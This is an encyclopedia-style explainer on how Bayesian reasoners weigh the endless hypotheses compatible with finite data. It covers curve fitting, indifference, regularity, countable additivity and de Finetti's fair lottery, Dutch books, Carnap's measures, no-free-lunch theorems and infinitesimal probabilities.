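# Priors over Unobserved Possibilities: How to Weigh the Endless Hypotheses That Fit the Data

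## What does it mean to give weight to every hypothesis that fits the data?

A prior is the probability a reasoner gives a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account. Priors matter most for hypotheses about things nobody has observed, such as the result of the next experiment or the cause of an unexplained death. Any finite body of evidence fits infinitely many such hypotheses, and philosophers and statisticians disagree about how a reasoner should divide belief among them. The question belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief, and to probability theory. Greek philosophers discussed a version of it around 300 BC. Most current work on it is by Bayesians, who represent strength of belief as a number between 0 and 1 and revise that number by a rule that goes back to Thomas Bayes in the eighteenth century.

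### Curves through the same points

Three measurements fall at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The straight line y = x passes through all three and gives 4 at x = 4. The curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also passes through them, because the added product is zero when x is 1, 2 or 3. At x = 4 the product is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, so this curve gives 10. Multiplying the product by any number c gives another curve through the same points, with the value 4 + 6c at x = 4. Curves that fit the three measurements can therefore give any value at x = 4.

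Jeffreys (1948), in *Theory of Probability*, made the same point about a falling body. Physicists say that its distance below a fixed level at time t is a + ut + ½gt², where a is the starting distance, u the starting speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. Let the observations at times t₁ to tₙ agree with this law exactly. They agree equally well with

a + ut + ½gt² + f(t)(t − t₁)(t − t₂)…(t − tₙ),

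where f is any function that stays finite at the observed times. At any other time a suitable f yields any distance whatever, and this holds between two past observations as much as after the last one. One more observation removes the laws that gave the wrong distance, but infinitely many remain, and they disagree about the moment after that. An applied mathematician picks the simplest law, Jeffreys wrote, and deductive logic cannot justify the choice.

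### How evidence moves weight

The hypothesis space is the set of mutually exclusive hypotheses over which a reasoner spreads probability. *Curve-Fitting for Bayesians?* (Belot, 2016) sets up the curve-fitting problem with a space of functions, one of which is the "mystery function" that links the two measured quantities. A hypothesis is compatible with the data if no observation so far rules it out. Its weight is the probability the reasoner gives it, called the prior before a piece of evidence is taken into account and the posterior afterward. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

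Suppose the graph has only its first two points, (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the reasoner has three hypotheses: the straight line, with a prior of 0.6; the cubic curve that leads to 10, with a prior of 0.1; and doubling, y = 2ˣ⁻¹, which runs 1, 2, 4, with a prior of 0.3. The third reading is 3, which fits the line and the cubic but not doubling. If the instrument never errs, the reasoner updates in two steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls zeroing and rescaling. The reasoner first sets the weight of doubling to zero, then divides the other two weights by their sum, 0.7, so that they add up to one again. The line ends at about 0.86 and the cubic at about 0.14.

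Real instruments err. Suppose this one shows the true value nine times in ten and a value one unit too low the rest of the time. A reading of 3 is then possible but unlikely under doubling. The reasoner multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides each product by their total, 0.66.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a reading of 3 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
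| Straight line | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Cubic | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Doubling | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The line was twice as probable as doubling before the reading and is eighteen times as probable after it. It was six times as probable as the cubic before the reading and still is, whichever instrument is used.

This follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives the posterior of a hypothesis H on evidence E as

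P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Write the theorem out for two hypotheses and divide one line by the other. The term P(E) is the same in both and cancels, which leaves

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

If the two hypotheses give the evidence the same likelihood, the first bracket equals one, and the ratio of posteriors is the ratio of priors. Evidence can change the ratio only through the likelihood ratios, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, "carry the full import of the evidence". So any preference a reasoner has for the line over the cubic after three points was already in the priors before the first point was observed.

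That preference carries over to predictions. With the faultless instrument, the reasoner who started at 0.6 for the line and 0.1 for the cubic now expects a 4 next with probability 0.86. Someone who started at 0.1 for the line and 0.6 for the cubic would use the same rule on the same three readings and expect a 10 with that probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a less artificial case. The rules of probability don't determine whether seeing a hundred ravens, all black, should make someone more confident that the next will be black. Their confidence can rise or fall, depending on their priors.

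More data will help decide between any particular pair of hypotheses. A fourth reading separates the line from the cubic, which differ by six units there. But it cannot rule out every alternative, since a curve with a further factor of (x − 4) fits all four points and diverges at the fifth. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves a general version for sequences of symbols that a computer could generate. Any finite record of observations, joined to any such continuation, is itself a hypothesis that fits the record. However long the record grows, every continuation that was possible at the start is still predicted by some hypothesis that fits the data.

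In scientific practice, priors not only break ties between hypotheses that fit the data equally well but can also outweigh a better fit. Jeffreys observed that physicists keep a simple law even though measurements seldom fall exactly on it and a polynomial with as many terms as there are measurements will pass through every one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jules Henri Poincaré*, the mathematician likewise took a law to be a more or less smooth curve that misses some of the points. In Bayesian terms, the polynomial has the higher likelihood but loses because its prior probability is much lower. If it makes the data five times as probable as the simple law does, but started out fifty times less probable, the simple law still leads by ten to one.

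### Three demands in one phrase

Giving weight to every hypothesis that fits the data can mean giving them all equal weight, giving each at least some weight, or giving each equal attention. People switch between these meanings, but an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

The strongest demand is that every hypothesis get equal weight. It rests on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. The demand can only apply to priors, or to hypotheses that fit the data equally well, because keeping the weights equal after a reading that favours some hypotheses over others would ignore the reading. In the table, doubling is still compatible with the data, but a reasoner who started with one third on each hypothesis would now give it only about 0.05.

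Even with that correction, the demand has odd results. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a watch that shows one o'clock. It may be one o'clock, or it may be three and the watch is two hours slow, or it may be ten in the morning and a friend has set the watch forward three hours as a joke. Each hypothesis explains the position of the hands, and one can invent endlessly many more. If all of them deserved equal belief, nobody could learn the time from a watch. Infinitely many equal positive weights also cannot add up to one, as probabilities must.

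Giving every hypothesis some weight is a much weaker requirement than giving them all equal weight. Philosophers call it regularity, and it means that every possibility gets a probability above zero. A reasoner can satisfy it over an endless list by giving the first hypothesis a half, the next a quarter, then an eighth and so on. The argument for regularity is that updating multiplies the prior probability, so no evidence can raise a prior of zero. Take a coin that is either fair or has heads on both sides. Someone who gives the two-headed coin a prior of zero will stay at zero however many heads come up. Someone who gives it a prior of 0.01 and then sees ten heads in a row should raise that to about 0.91, because a fair coin produces such a run only once in 1,024 tries.

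Muhlstein makes the same complaint about any learner that excludes some hypotheses from the start, because if one of them is true, no number of observations will reveal the mistake. But if the hypotheses can be put in a list that includes the true one, and each has a positive prior, updating on enough data brings the reasoner arbitrarily close to certainty in the truth. Belot, in *Mechanical Turkeys*, states this result for data that arrive one item at a time, and adds that the situation is different for learners who must compute their answers. The result also sets no limit on how much data is needed, and a true hypothesis with a tiny prior may need a very long record to overtake its rivals.

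People can give weight to far more hypotheses than they have time to think about or investigate. A visitor following street signs to an unfamiliar house could wonder whether somebody has switched the signs, or whether the map has a misprint in just that area. Rathmanner and Hutter use such examples to argue that people need a preference for simple explanations in order to function, because so many explanations are conceivable. The visitor can keep following the signs without ruling out a switch, by giving a small probability to that and many other mishaps as a group.

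A finite reasoner cannot give equal attention to infinitely many hypotheses, and even with a short list, the Bayesian ideal is hard to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection that the standard rules require degrees of belief exact to potentially infinitely many digits and certainty about every truth of logic. Bayesians reply that an ideal can guide people who will never reach it. That may be a fair defence of precise weights, but it is no reason to spend as long considering the switched signs as the route.

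### The dispute

The oldest statement of the view that we should keep every hypothesis that fits the data is in Epicurus's *Letter to Pythocles*. He held that events in the heavens may have a variety of causes, which people on the ground cannot inspect. He wrote that those who reject one explanation but keep another that fits the appearances equally well "fall away from the study of nature altogether and tumble into myth". Rathmanner and Hutter condense this to "keep them all" and retell an illustration from one of his followers. Someone sees a dead body in the distance. Poison, disease or an attack could each explain the death, and until a closer look is possible, the only way to be sure of including the true cause is to list every candidate.

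Epicurus had no numerical probabilities, so it is hard to say whether he wanted equal weights or just a complete list. His remark that the face in the moon "may equally well arise" from different causes suggests equal weights. But he seems to have required more of an explanation than compatibility with the data, since he admitted only what one "may plausibly" allege and used familiar things on earth as a guide to the heavens.

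Rathmanner and Hutter, who take the modern inclusive position, require the hypothesis space to contain the truth, and infer that a reasoner should consider any hypothesis that may be true, however unlikely. They also acknowledge a drawback, which is that weights sum to one, so each added hypothesis reduces the weight left for the others. Their limit on a Bayesian predictor's total error grows with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior of the true hypothesis. If many unhelpful additions lower w from a tenth to a thousandth, the limit triples, which matters in the short run but is a modest increase for a hundredfold reduction in w.

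Others would give weight only to the possibilities that affect a decision. The same two authors come close to this view when they remark that, from a purely utilitarian point of view, only predictions matter, not the models behind them. On this view, an engineer who will never need a value beyond x = 3 does not have to choose between two curves that differ only past that point.

A third group thinks that fitting the data only qualifies a hypothesis for consideration, so its weight must come from something else. Jeffreys based the weights on simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds whether a hypothesis is ad hoc and whether it offers a reasonable causal mechanism, and notes that a doctor should start from how common each disease is among patients of the relevant kind. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the rules of probability and any other requirements of consistency.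 Objective Bayesians want unbiased priors, which leads many of them back to some form of indifference.

The equal-likelihood result supports this third party, at least against anyone who relies on fit alone. Gilboa and Samuelson (2011) illustrate the problem in *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference* with the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8. Doubling gives 16 as the next term, but a fourth-degree polynomial that matches all four numbers gives 7. They then model a reasoner who must predict an endless series of zeros and ones, using theories rich enough to fit any finite record. For each surviving theory that predicts 0 next, another predicts 1. A reasoner who ranks theories by fit alone and picks among the best without bias is therefore right half the time and never improves, even with unlimited memory and computing power.

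A reasoner could also put the theories in a fixed order in advance and always use the first one that still fits the data. Only finitely many false theories come before the true one. Each of them either makes a wrong prediction and is dropped or keeps predicting correctly, so the reasoner eventually stops making errors. The order could reflect simplicity, elegance or familiarity. Gilboa and Samuelson find that many different orders work, provided they distinguish finely enough between theories, so the reasoner cannot use eventual success to choose among these orders.

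## Can all the compatible hypotheses get equal weight?

Six hypotheses can each get a weight of one sixth. Equal weighting becomes a problem when the list of hypotheses is countably infinite, meaning that it runs 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. All the computable continuations of a finite record form such a list. Suppose exactly one hypothesis on the list is true, so the weights must sum to one, and every hypothesis has the same weight c.

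Suppose every hypothesis in an infinite list gets the same probability, c. If c is positive, the probabilities of any more than 1/c hypotheses add up to more than one, and the whole list sums to infinity. At one in a million each, for example, the first 1,000,001 hypotheses already exceed one. If c is zero, the whole list sums to zero. Probabilities cannot be negative, so no value of c gives a total of one.

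We can rule out a positive c using only finite sums, but ruling out zero requires adding up the entire list. That step relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable union of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. Someone who accepts additivity only for finite collections can give each hypothesis probability zero and still give the whole list a probability of one.

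### A fair lottery on the integers

The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti rejected countable additivity. He imagined a lottery with one ticket for every positive integer, all equally likely to win. Howson (2024) sets out his case in *Beyond finite additivity*. Mathematicians allow a uniform distribution over a finite set and over an interval of real numbers, where each single point has probability zero. De Finetti saw no reason to forbid one over the integers. Countable additivity also forces a bias on anyone who accepts it, because if the probabilities of an endless list of tickets sum to one, some finite batch at the start of the list must hold at least 99% of the total. De Finetti thought a formal axiom should not impose such an opinion.

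The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in which the bias looks perverse. Infinitely many rocks lie on a slope. Concrete holds rock 1 firmly, rock 2 is slightly looser, rock 3 looser still, and so on. One rock has just rolled down. It would be odd to think this rock is more likely to be one of the first million than one of the second million, since the first million are held more firmly. Yet under countable additivity there must be some number n, perhaps much larger than a million, for which the first n rocks are more likely to include the fallen rock than the next n.

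Even if de Finetti's lottery is coherent, it is of little use for weighing hypotheses. Every hypothesis on the list has weight zero, and updating cannot raise that weight unless the evidence had probability zero. Otherwise, the reasoner can learn about infinite groups of hypotheses but can never come to favour a particular one.

### The price of dropping countable additivity

The mathematician Lester Dubins put an awkward case to de Finetti. A machine is about to display a positive integer. Either it runs the fair lottery, or it tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and displays the number of tosses, so that n has probability 1/2ⁿ. A reasoner gives each hypothesis probability 1/2. If the machine displays 7, which had probability 1/128 under the coin hypothesis and zero under the fair lottery, the probability of the fair lottery drops to zero. Any other number would have the same effect,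 so the reasoner knows before seeing the number that they will become certain of the coin hypothesis, yet they still give it probability 1/2.

This can cost the reasoner money. If they give the fair lottery a probability of one half, they would pay 40 cents for a slip worth a dollar if the machine runs that lottery. Once a number appears, they would sell the slip for a cent. They lose 39 cents whatever the number is. This takes only two trades, although the plan has to cover every number. DiBella (2022), in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*, mentions the related objection that without countable additivity, people cannot safely choose an option on the ground that it is better in every possible case.

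De Finetti admitted that Dubins's result looked paradoxical, but he attributed this to the usual surprises of moving from the finite to the infinite, which he thought people would get used to. Howson thinks the result comes very close to a contradiction, and he blocks it with a rule weaker than countable additivity. Under this rule, if each of a countable set of propositions is certain, so is their conjunction. He argues for it on the grounds that valid deduction should preserve certainty. In the fair lottery, each ticket is certain to lose, so by Howson's rule it is certain that every ticket will lose, although one must win.

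A follower of de Finetti can answer that this rule assumes the point at issue, since anyone who accepts the fair lottery already rejects the rule. Howson had earlier defended a different solution, restricting the standard rule for updating. In the later paper he calls that "a strategy of despair", because updating is how Bayesians learn from experience.

Hoek (2020), in *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis*, generalises Dubins's case. Take any hypothesis that assigns chances to an endless list of outcomes but whose chances sum to only 1 − ε, so that an amount ε is missing. Hoek constructs a rival that gives the nth outcome the chance

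Ch\*(n) = (1 + ε) × Ch(n) + ε²/2ⁿ,

where Ch(n) is the chance under the original hypothesis. The rival's chances sum to (1 + ε)(1 − ε) + ε², which is exactly one. And the rival gives every outcome a higher chance than the original does, so whatever happens will favour the rival. For the fair lottery, ε is one and every Ch(n) is zero, and the formula yields Dubins's coin.

Hoek's own example is a shaman who claims to draw the number n with chance 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. These chances add up to a half. The coin gives each number twice the chance, so each draw favours the coin by two to one, and ten draws favour it by 1,024 to one. We can know this before seeing any draws. The argument assumes that the reasoner gives the coin hypothesis some prior probability, updates in the standard way, and sets likelihoods equal to the stated chances.

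This argument is about physical chances, and Hoek says that degrees of belief may be different. Nobody has described a plausible physical process that would run a fair lottery on the integers, whereas dividing one's belief equally over an endless list can seem rational. Easwaran, in *Why Countable Additivity?*, extends the argument to belief. His principle is that one probability function cannot make every item on an exclusive and exhaustive list likelier than another function does. Otherwise every ticket holder in the fair lottery would be better off in the coin lottery, though each lottery has only one winner. Likewise, a scientist who moved from equal weights to the coin's weights would become more confident of every rival theory at once.

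Some events are more likely in the fair lottery. The winning number is certain to be above ten, while with the coin the chance of that is only 1 in 1,024. A defender might cite such cases, but Easwaran thinks they make matters worse, since each particular number above ten is still less likely in the fair lottery.

The most familiar objection to de Finetti is that his view permits a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Someone who gives each ticket zero probability of winning should be willing to promise, for nothing, to pay a dollar if it wins. If they make this promise for every ticket, they are sure to lose a dollar. De Finetti replied that the argument depends on any sum of fair bets being fair. That may be close enough to true for the two or three small bets needed to defend the ordinary rules of probability, but assuming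 it for infinitely many bets begs the question.

Easwaran, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, has the seller charge a little for each ticket, so that every sale looks strictly profitable. The seller charges a third of a dollar for ticket 1, a ninth for ticket 2, a twenty-seventh for ticket 3 and so on. The seller collects 50 cents in total but must pay out a dollar.

Infinite sets of bets can also guarantee a loss for people who obey countable additivity, which suggests that a sure loss is no sign of irrationality. The philosopher Vann McGee gives an example with a fair coin. The first bet loses £1 on heads and wins £3 on tails. The second loses £4 if the first toss is tails and wins £12 if the first tails comes on the second toss. Later bets follow the same pattern with growing stakes. Each bet is worth £1 on average, but anyone who takes them all loses £1 for certain. Lopez-Wild, in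 *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, attributes this loss to the unlimited stakes. If the running total must stay within some fixed bound, then by a theorem of the statistician David Freedman only people who violate countable additivity can face a sure loss. The ticket seller's bets meet that condition, so McGee's example does not defend the fair lottery, although de Finetti could still refuse to add up infinitely many bets.

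*Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* (Bartha, 2004) argues that countable additivity plausibly fails for this lottery, but that such exceptions can be identified and isolated without affecting the principle's use in the philosophy of science. DiBella argues instead that the fair lottery is no worse than the uniform distribution on an interval, which almost everyone accepts. He uses comparisons of probability rather than numbers, and assumes that an impossible event is never at least as probable as a possible one. He also adopts a comparative counterpart of countable additivity: if B is at least as probable as every set in a growing series, it is at least as probable as their union.

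These assumptions conflict with a fair choice among the points of an interval. Suppose A is an endless sequence of points from the interval, and B is A without its first point. B contains as many points as one likes, so it is at least as probable as the first ten points of A, the first hundred, and so on. By the comparative rule, B is then at least as probable as the whole of A. But A is B plus one more possible point, so A must also be more probable than B. DiBella's result therefore challenges the view that a fair choice from the interval is acceptable but the lottery is not. It doesn't give individual hypotheses any usable weight, since a point in the interval also has a numerical probability of zero.

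### Equal weights on a finite list

A finite list has none of these problems, and its hypotheses can always get equal weights. But equal weights can still make learning impossible. Suppose the hypotheses are all the sequences of N zeros and ones, where N is more than ten. There are 2ᴺ of them, so each gets a weight of 1/2ᴺ. If the first ten digits turn out to be ones, the sequences that begin this way keep equal weights, and half of them have a one as the eleventh digit. The probability that the next digit is a one is therefore 1/2, just as it was at the start and as it would be after a million ones.

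Now suppose the digits come from tosses of a coin with an unknown bias θ, the chance of a one on each toss, and our belief is spread evenly over all values of θ from 0 to 1. The chance of ten ones in a row is θ¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all the biases. The chance of eleven in a row is θ¹¹, which averages 1/12. Dividing the second average by the first gives the probability that the next digit after ten ones is also a one, which is 11/12. In general, after s ones in n tosses, the probability that the next digit is a one is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used this formula to calculate the probability that the sun would rise the next day.

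Rathmanner and Hutter, who derive the formula, also repeat a well-known joke against it, in which a ten-year-old child has an 11/12 probability of living another year and an eighty-year-old man has an 81/82 probability. The formula doesn't apply there, because we know a good deal about ageing and the years of a life are not independent trials with a constant chance of survival. Laplace gave a similar warning about his sunrise example.

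Both reasoners started with equal weights and saw the same ten ones, but one still puts the probability that the next result is a one at 1/2, while the other puts it at 11/12. Three tosses are enough to show how the two reasoners differ.

| Ones in three tosses | Sequences | Weight of each if sequences are equal | Weight of each if biases are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 110, 101, 011 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
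| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 000 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

For three tosses, equal weight on every bias gives each possible number of ones, from zero to three, a probability of 1/4, split equally among the sequences with that number. The sequences 000 and 111 each get the full 1/4 because no other sequence has the same number of ones, while 110 is one of three sequences with two ones, so it gets 1/12. After two ones, 111 is therefore three times as probable as 110, and the next toss has a 3/4 probability of being a one.

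The philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied both ways of dividing belief in the mid-twentieth century. In his terminology, a state description is a complete account of which individuals have which properties, while a structure description records only how many individuals have each combination of properties. His measure m† gives every state description equal weight. His measure m\* gives every structure description equal weight, then divides that weight equally among the state descriptions that fit it. If the individuals are tosses and the only property is landing as a one, the two measures give the two columns of weights in the table. Carnap rejected m† in favor of m\* because a reasoner who used m† would never learn from experience.

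According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap required that two sentences have equal priors if they differ only by a swap of names. Both of his measures meet this requirement, since relabelling the tosses changes neither column. The reason for preferring m\* must therefore be the belief, or the hope, that the tosses are informative about one another, rather than symmetry between them.

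Giving every sequence equal weight implies a very strong opinion about long sequences, though it may look like the more modest choice because it goes down to the finest details. Of all the sequences of 1,000 binary digits, more than 99% have between 450 and 550 ones, so a reasoner who weights them equally is almost certain, before seeing any digits, that about half will be ones. A reasoner who weights biases equally gives that range a probability of about 10%.

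The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s, start from the same kind of equal weighting. For prediction, the standard version averages a learner's performance on unseen questions over every possible rule linking questions to answers, giving each rule the same weight and treating all mistakes as equally bad. On those assumptions, every learning method has the same average score. In the digit example, each ten-digit opening can continue with a one or a zero, so any method of predicting the eleventh digit is right half the time on average. The companion theorems about search average equally over all the ways of assigning values to a finite set of options, and count only options not yet tried.

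Rathmanner and Hutter find the assumption of equal weights absurd as a description of the world, because it makes random data as likely as structured data. Even after a long run of black ravens, the next raven would be as likely to be white as black. This is a good reason not to adopt equal weights, but the theorems still hold, because they only describe what follows from adopting them. To expect to beat guessing, a learner must put unequal weights on the possible sequences. Those weights are hard to justify by their past success. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that critics call this justification circular, since it uses induction to defend induction.

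### Dividing the possibilities

Both reasoners in the coin example could claim to follow the principle of indifference, but one applied it to sequences and the other to biases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler case, adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A square has sides between 1 and 4 centimetres long, and we know nothing else about it. If we divide the lengths into three equal intervals and give each the same probability, a side between 1 and 2 centimetres has a probability of 1/3. But we could instead divide the possible areas, which run from 1 to 16 square centimetres, into fifteen equal intervals with the same probability. An area between 1 and 4 square centimetres then has a probability of 3/15, or 1/5. The squares with sides between 1 and 2 centimetres are the same squares as those with areas between 1 and 4 square centimetres, so they cannot have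 both probabilities.

The philosopher Roger White defends the principle by arguing that it applies only once somebody has judged the evidence to be balanced between certain possibilities, and that at least one of the judgments in this case must be wrong. The judgments conflict even before anyone assigns probabilities. If equal ranges of length have equal support, then a side of 1 to 2 centimetres has as much support as a side of 2 to 3. Those sides give areas of 1 to 4 and 4 to 9 square centimetres. If equal ranges of area have equal support, the second range must have more support because it is wider. White's reply clears the principle of contradiction, but people still need some other way to tell when evidence is balanced.

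Carnap based the weights on symmetries between names in a language. Critics usually object that the weights then depend too much on the choice of language. Others have weakened the principle so that it no longer yields exact numbers. The economist John Maynard Keynes illustrated a reason for doing so with two urns. One holds five white balls and five black ones, and the other holds ten black and white balls in unknown proportions. The principle seems to give a probability of 1/2 for drawing white from either, yet we know much less about the second urn. Some Bayesians would let the probability for that urn be the whole interval from 0 to 1, and Benjamin Eva defends a version of the principle that only compares probabilities.

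White keeps exact probabilities, and the urns can still differ even if both start at 1/2. Suppose somebody draws ten white balls in a row, replacing each one. For the urn with five balls of each colour, the probability that the next draw is white is still 1/2. For the other urn, a reasoner who began with equal weight on each of the eleven possible mixtures should now put it at about 0.95. The difference in knowledge affects how much the reasoner's probability changes in response to the evidence. But giving the mixtures equal weight is again a choice. If the reasoner had instead given equal weight to every way of colouring the ten individual balls, most of the prior would have gone to fairly even mixtures, and the same ten draws would have changed the probability less.

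Harold Jeffreys and the physicist E. T. Jaynes offer a more definite rule for the square. Someone who does not know the scale of a thing should assign the same probabilities whatever units they measure it in, which means giving equal weight to equal ratios rather than equal differences. The ranges from 1 to 2 centimetres and from 2 to 4 centimetres each span a doubling of the side, so the probability that the side is under 2 centimetres is 1/2. Using area gives the same answer, because the corresponding ranges, 1 to 4 and 4 to 16 square centimetres, each span a factor of four.

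The solution depends on the example's limits on the side length. If the side could be any length from 1 centimetre up, the doublings would run from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on without end. Each would need the same weight, so they would form another fair lottery on the integers.

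## Can every hypothesis get at least some weight?

A reasoner who gives up on equal weights can still accept regularity, which requires giving every possibility some positive weight. This is possible for an endless list of hypotheses, because the weights can shrink fast enough to add up to 1. But some hypothesis spaces contain more hypotheses than even an endless list can hold, and if the weights are real numbers, they cannot all be positive.

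### What counts as possible

Philosophers who accept regularity disagree about which possibilities it covers. According to Tang's *Regularity Reformulated*, Abner Shimony and Rudolf Carnap applied it to everything that logic allows, while Robert Stalnaker applied it only to what the reasoner's knowledge leaves open. Tang thinks the logical version is too strong, because people can reasonably be certain that they exist, although logic alone does not guarantee it. The knowledge version may be too weak, because someone who knows that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BC could give that claim a probability of one, even though their evidence is open to dispute.

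Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, counts a proposition as possible for a reasoner unless the reasoner is certain that it is false. Someone can therefore believe that no asteroid hit the Earth in a given year and still treat a collision as possible. If reasoners are certain only of logic and the data, regularity in this sense requires them to give positive weight to every hypothesis compatible with the data.

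### The case against zero

The main argument for regularity is that a reasoner who gives the two-headed coin a prior of zero can never come to believe in it. The philosopher David Lewis complained that such a reasoner "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence".

Lewis also worried about evidence with a prior probability of zero. Updating on it with Bayes' theorem requires dividing by zero, which leaves every posterior undefined. He argued that if people can learn anything that is possible, everything possible needs a positive probability.

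Brian Skyrms, following Shimony and others, used a betting argument. The Dutch book against the fair lottery needed a promise about every ticket, but Skyrms objected to even one. Someone who gives a hypothesis probability zero should consider it fair to promise, for nothing in return, to pay a dollar if the hypothesis is true. That promise might cost them a dollar and cannot earn them anything. Shimony called people strictly coherent if they never accept bets that could lose them money overall but could not make them any, and he argued that strict coherence requires regularity.

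Easwaran suspects that a simpler argument persuades most people. A contradiction has probability zero, and a hypothesis that might be true is surely more likely than a contradiction, so its probability should be above zero.

### More hypotheses than numbers can cover

Only countably many mutually exclusive hypotheses can have positive probability. For any positive whole number n, at most n of them can each have a probability of 1/n or more, because n + 1 of them would have a total of at least (n + 1)/n, which is more than one. Every positive probability is at least 1/n for some n. A reasoner could therefore list all the hypotheses with positive probability by starting with any that has probability one, then adding those with at least 1/2, then those with at least 1/3, and so on. Each step adds only finitely many, and every hypothesis with positive probability eventually appears.

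Many hypothesis spaces are larger than that. For example, the family y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) has a different curve through the three measurements for every real number c. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list contains all the real numbers. His best-known argument uses endless sequences of zeros and ones. Any list of them leaves out the sequence whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first sequence, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second, and so on, because that sequence differs from every sequence on the list in at least one digit.

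A reasoner could give positive weight to every curve where c is a fraction, because there are only countably many fractions. But all except countably many curves must get zero weight. Dropping countable additivity would not change this, since the proof adds only finitely many probabilities at a time.

The problem is limited because a group of hypotheses can have positive weight even when none of its members does. If belief is spread evenly over the values of c from 0 to 1, the range from 0.3 to 0.4 has a probability of 1/10, though each exact value in it has zero. That is enough for someone who needs only a rough prediction at x = 4. Regularity still fails for exact hypotheses, and some of them are worth taking seriously. Easwaran's examples include a dart whose centre lands exactly on the line that divides the board in half, a fair coin that comes up heads for ever, and the exact value of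 a physical constant. Measurements of the constant leave a range of values open, and we can divide that range into a thousand or a million parts that seem about equally likely. No single value can then have more than a tiny probability, and the same reasoning with more parts rules out every positive real number as its probability.

Someone could insist that no quantity in nature has an exact value, but being certain of that would be rather dogmatic. One could also restrict the hypotheses to a list, such as those a computer program can express, but this gives zero weight to everything else.

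### Infinitesimal weights

Lewis and Skyrms proposed in 1980 to save regularity by letting probabilities be hyperreal numbers, which Abraham Robinson constructed in the 1960s. The hyperreals include all the real numbers and also infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n.

Easwaran explains why such numbers exist. The argument starts with all the true statements about real numbers in a first-order language, which can generalise about numbers but not about arbitrary sets of them. It then adds a new symbol, ε, and the statements that ε is greater than 0, less than 1/2, less than 1/3 and so on without end. An ordinary number can satisfy any finite selection of these statements. If the smallest limit in the selection is 1/1,000, for instance, ε can be 1/2,000. By the compactness theorem, a standard result in logic, a set of statements in such a language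 can all be true together if every finite selection of them can. So some number system contains an ε that satisfies the whole endless list, and the usual rules of arithmetic still hold there. That system also contains 2ε, ε² and the infinitely large number 1/ε.

If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere along an interval, these numbers let us divide the interval into N segments, where N is an infinitely large whole number, and give each segment probability 1/N. The total is N × 1/N, which is one. In 1969 Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg used a division of this kind to give every point of the interval a positive probability.

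It is less clear whether this can be done for every set of possibilities. *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity* (Pruss, 2012) presents a theorem that, for any probability measure whose values can be ranked from smallest to largest, some set of exclusive options is so large that at least one option must get zero. Defenders of infinitesimals can answer that nobody has to choose a number system in advance, because for any set of possibilities, however large, some hyperreal measure gives them all positive probability. Alan Hájek compares this to an arms race, in which one side enlarges the set of possibilities and the other enlarges the set of numbers.

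Infinitesimal weights also do little for open-mindedness, the main reason for wanting regularity. Suppose a hypothesis has an infinitesimal prior ε, and we then observe evidence that had a probability of one in a million. The posterior is at most a million times ε, which is still smaller than every positive real number. Easwaran points out that the posterior stays infinitesimal after any evidence with an ordinary positive probability. It can reach 1/2 only if the evidence was infinitesimally probable, like the exact reading of a perfectly precise instrument.

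### An endless run of heads

Williamson (2007), in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?*, argued that infinitesimals fail even on their own terms. Someone tosses a fair coin once a second for ever. Let A be the event that every toss lands heads, and B the event that every toss from the second onward lands heads. The argument has four steps:

1. The first toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads.
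2. The tosses are independent, and A occurs if and only if the first toss lands heads and B occurs. So P(A) = ½ × P(B).
3. A and B are "isomorphic" events, meaning that they have the same physical structure. Each is an endless run of heads with a fair coin, one toss a second, and B merely starts a second later. So P(A) = P(B).
4. Therefore P(A) = ½ × P(A), and the only number equal to half of itself is zero.

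The algebra is the same for infinitesimals as for real numbers. Yet A seems possible, since a fair coin could produce this sequence just as it could produce any other. If A is possible, regularity is false.

Most of the dispute has been about the third step. Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument*, rejects it because the two events are not isomorphic. In the usual mathematical model, an event is the set of complete sequences in which it occurs. A contains only the all-heads sequence, while B contains two sequences because the first toss can land either way, so their members cannot be paired one to one. Howson also restates the argument using shifts along a sequence of tosses, which avoids the claim about isomorphism, but he thinks this version fails too.

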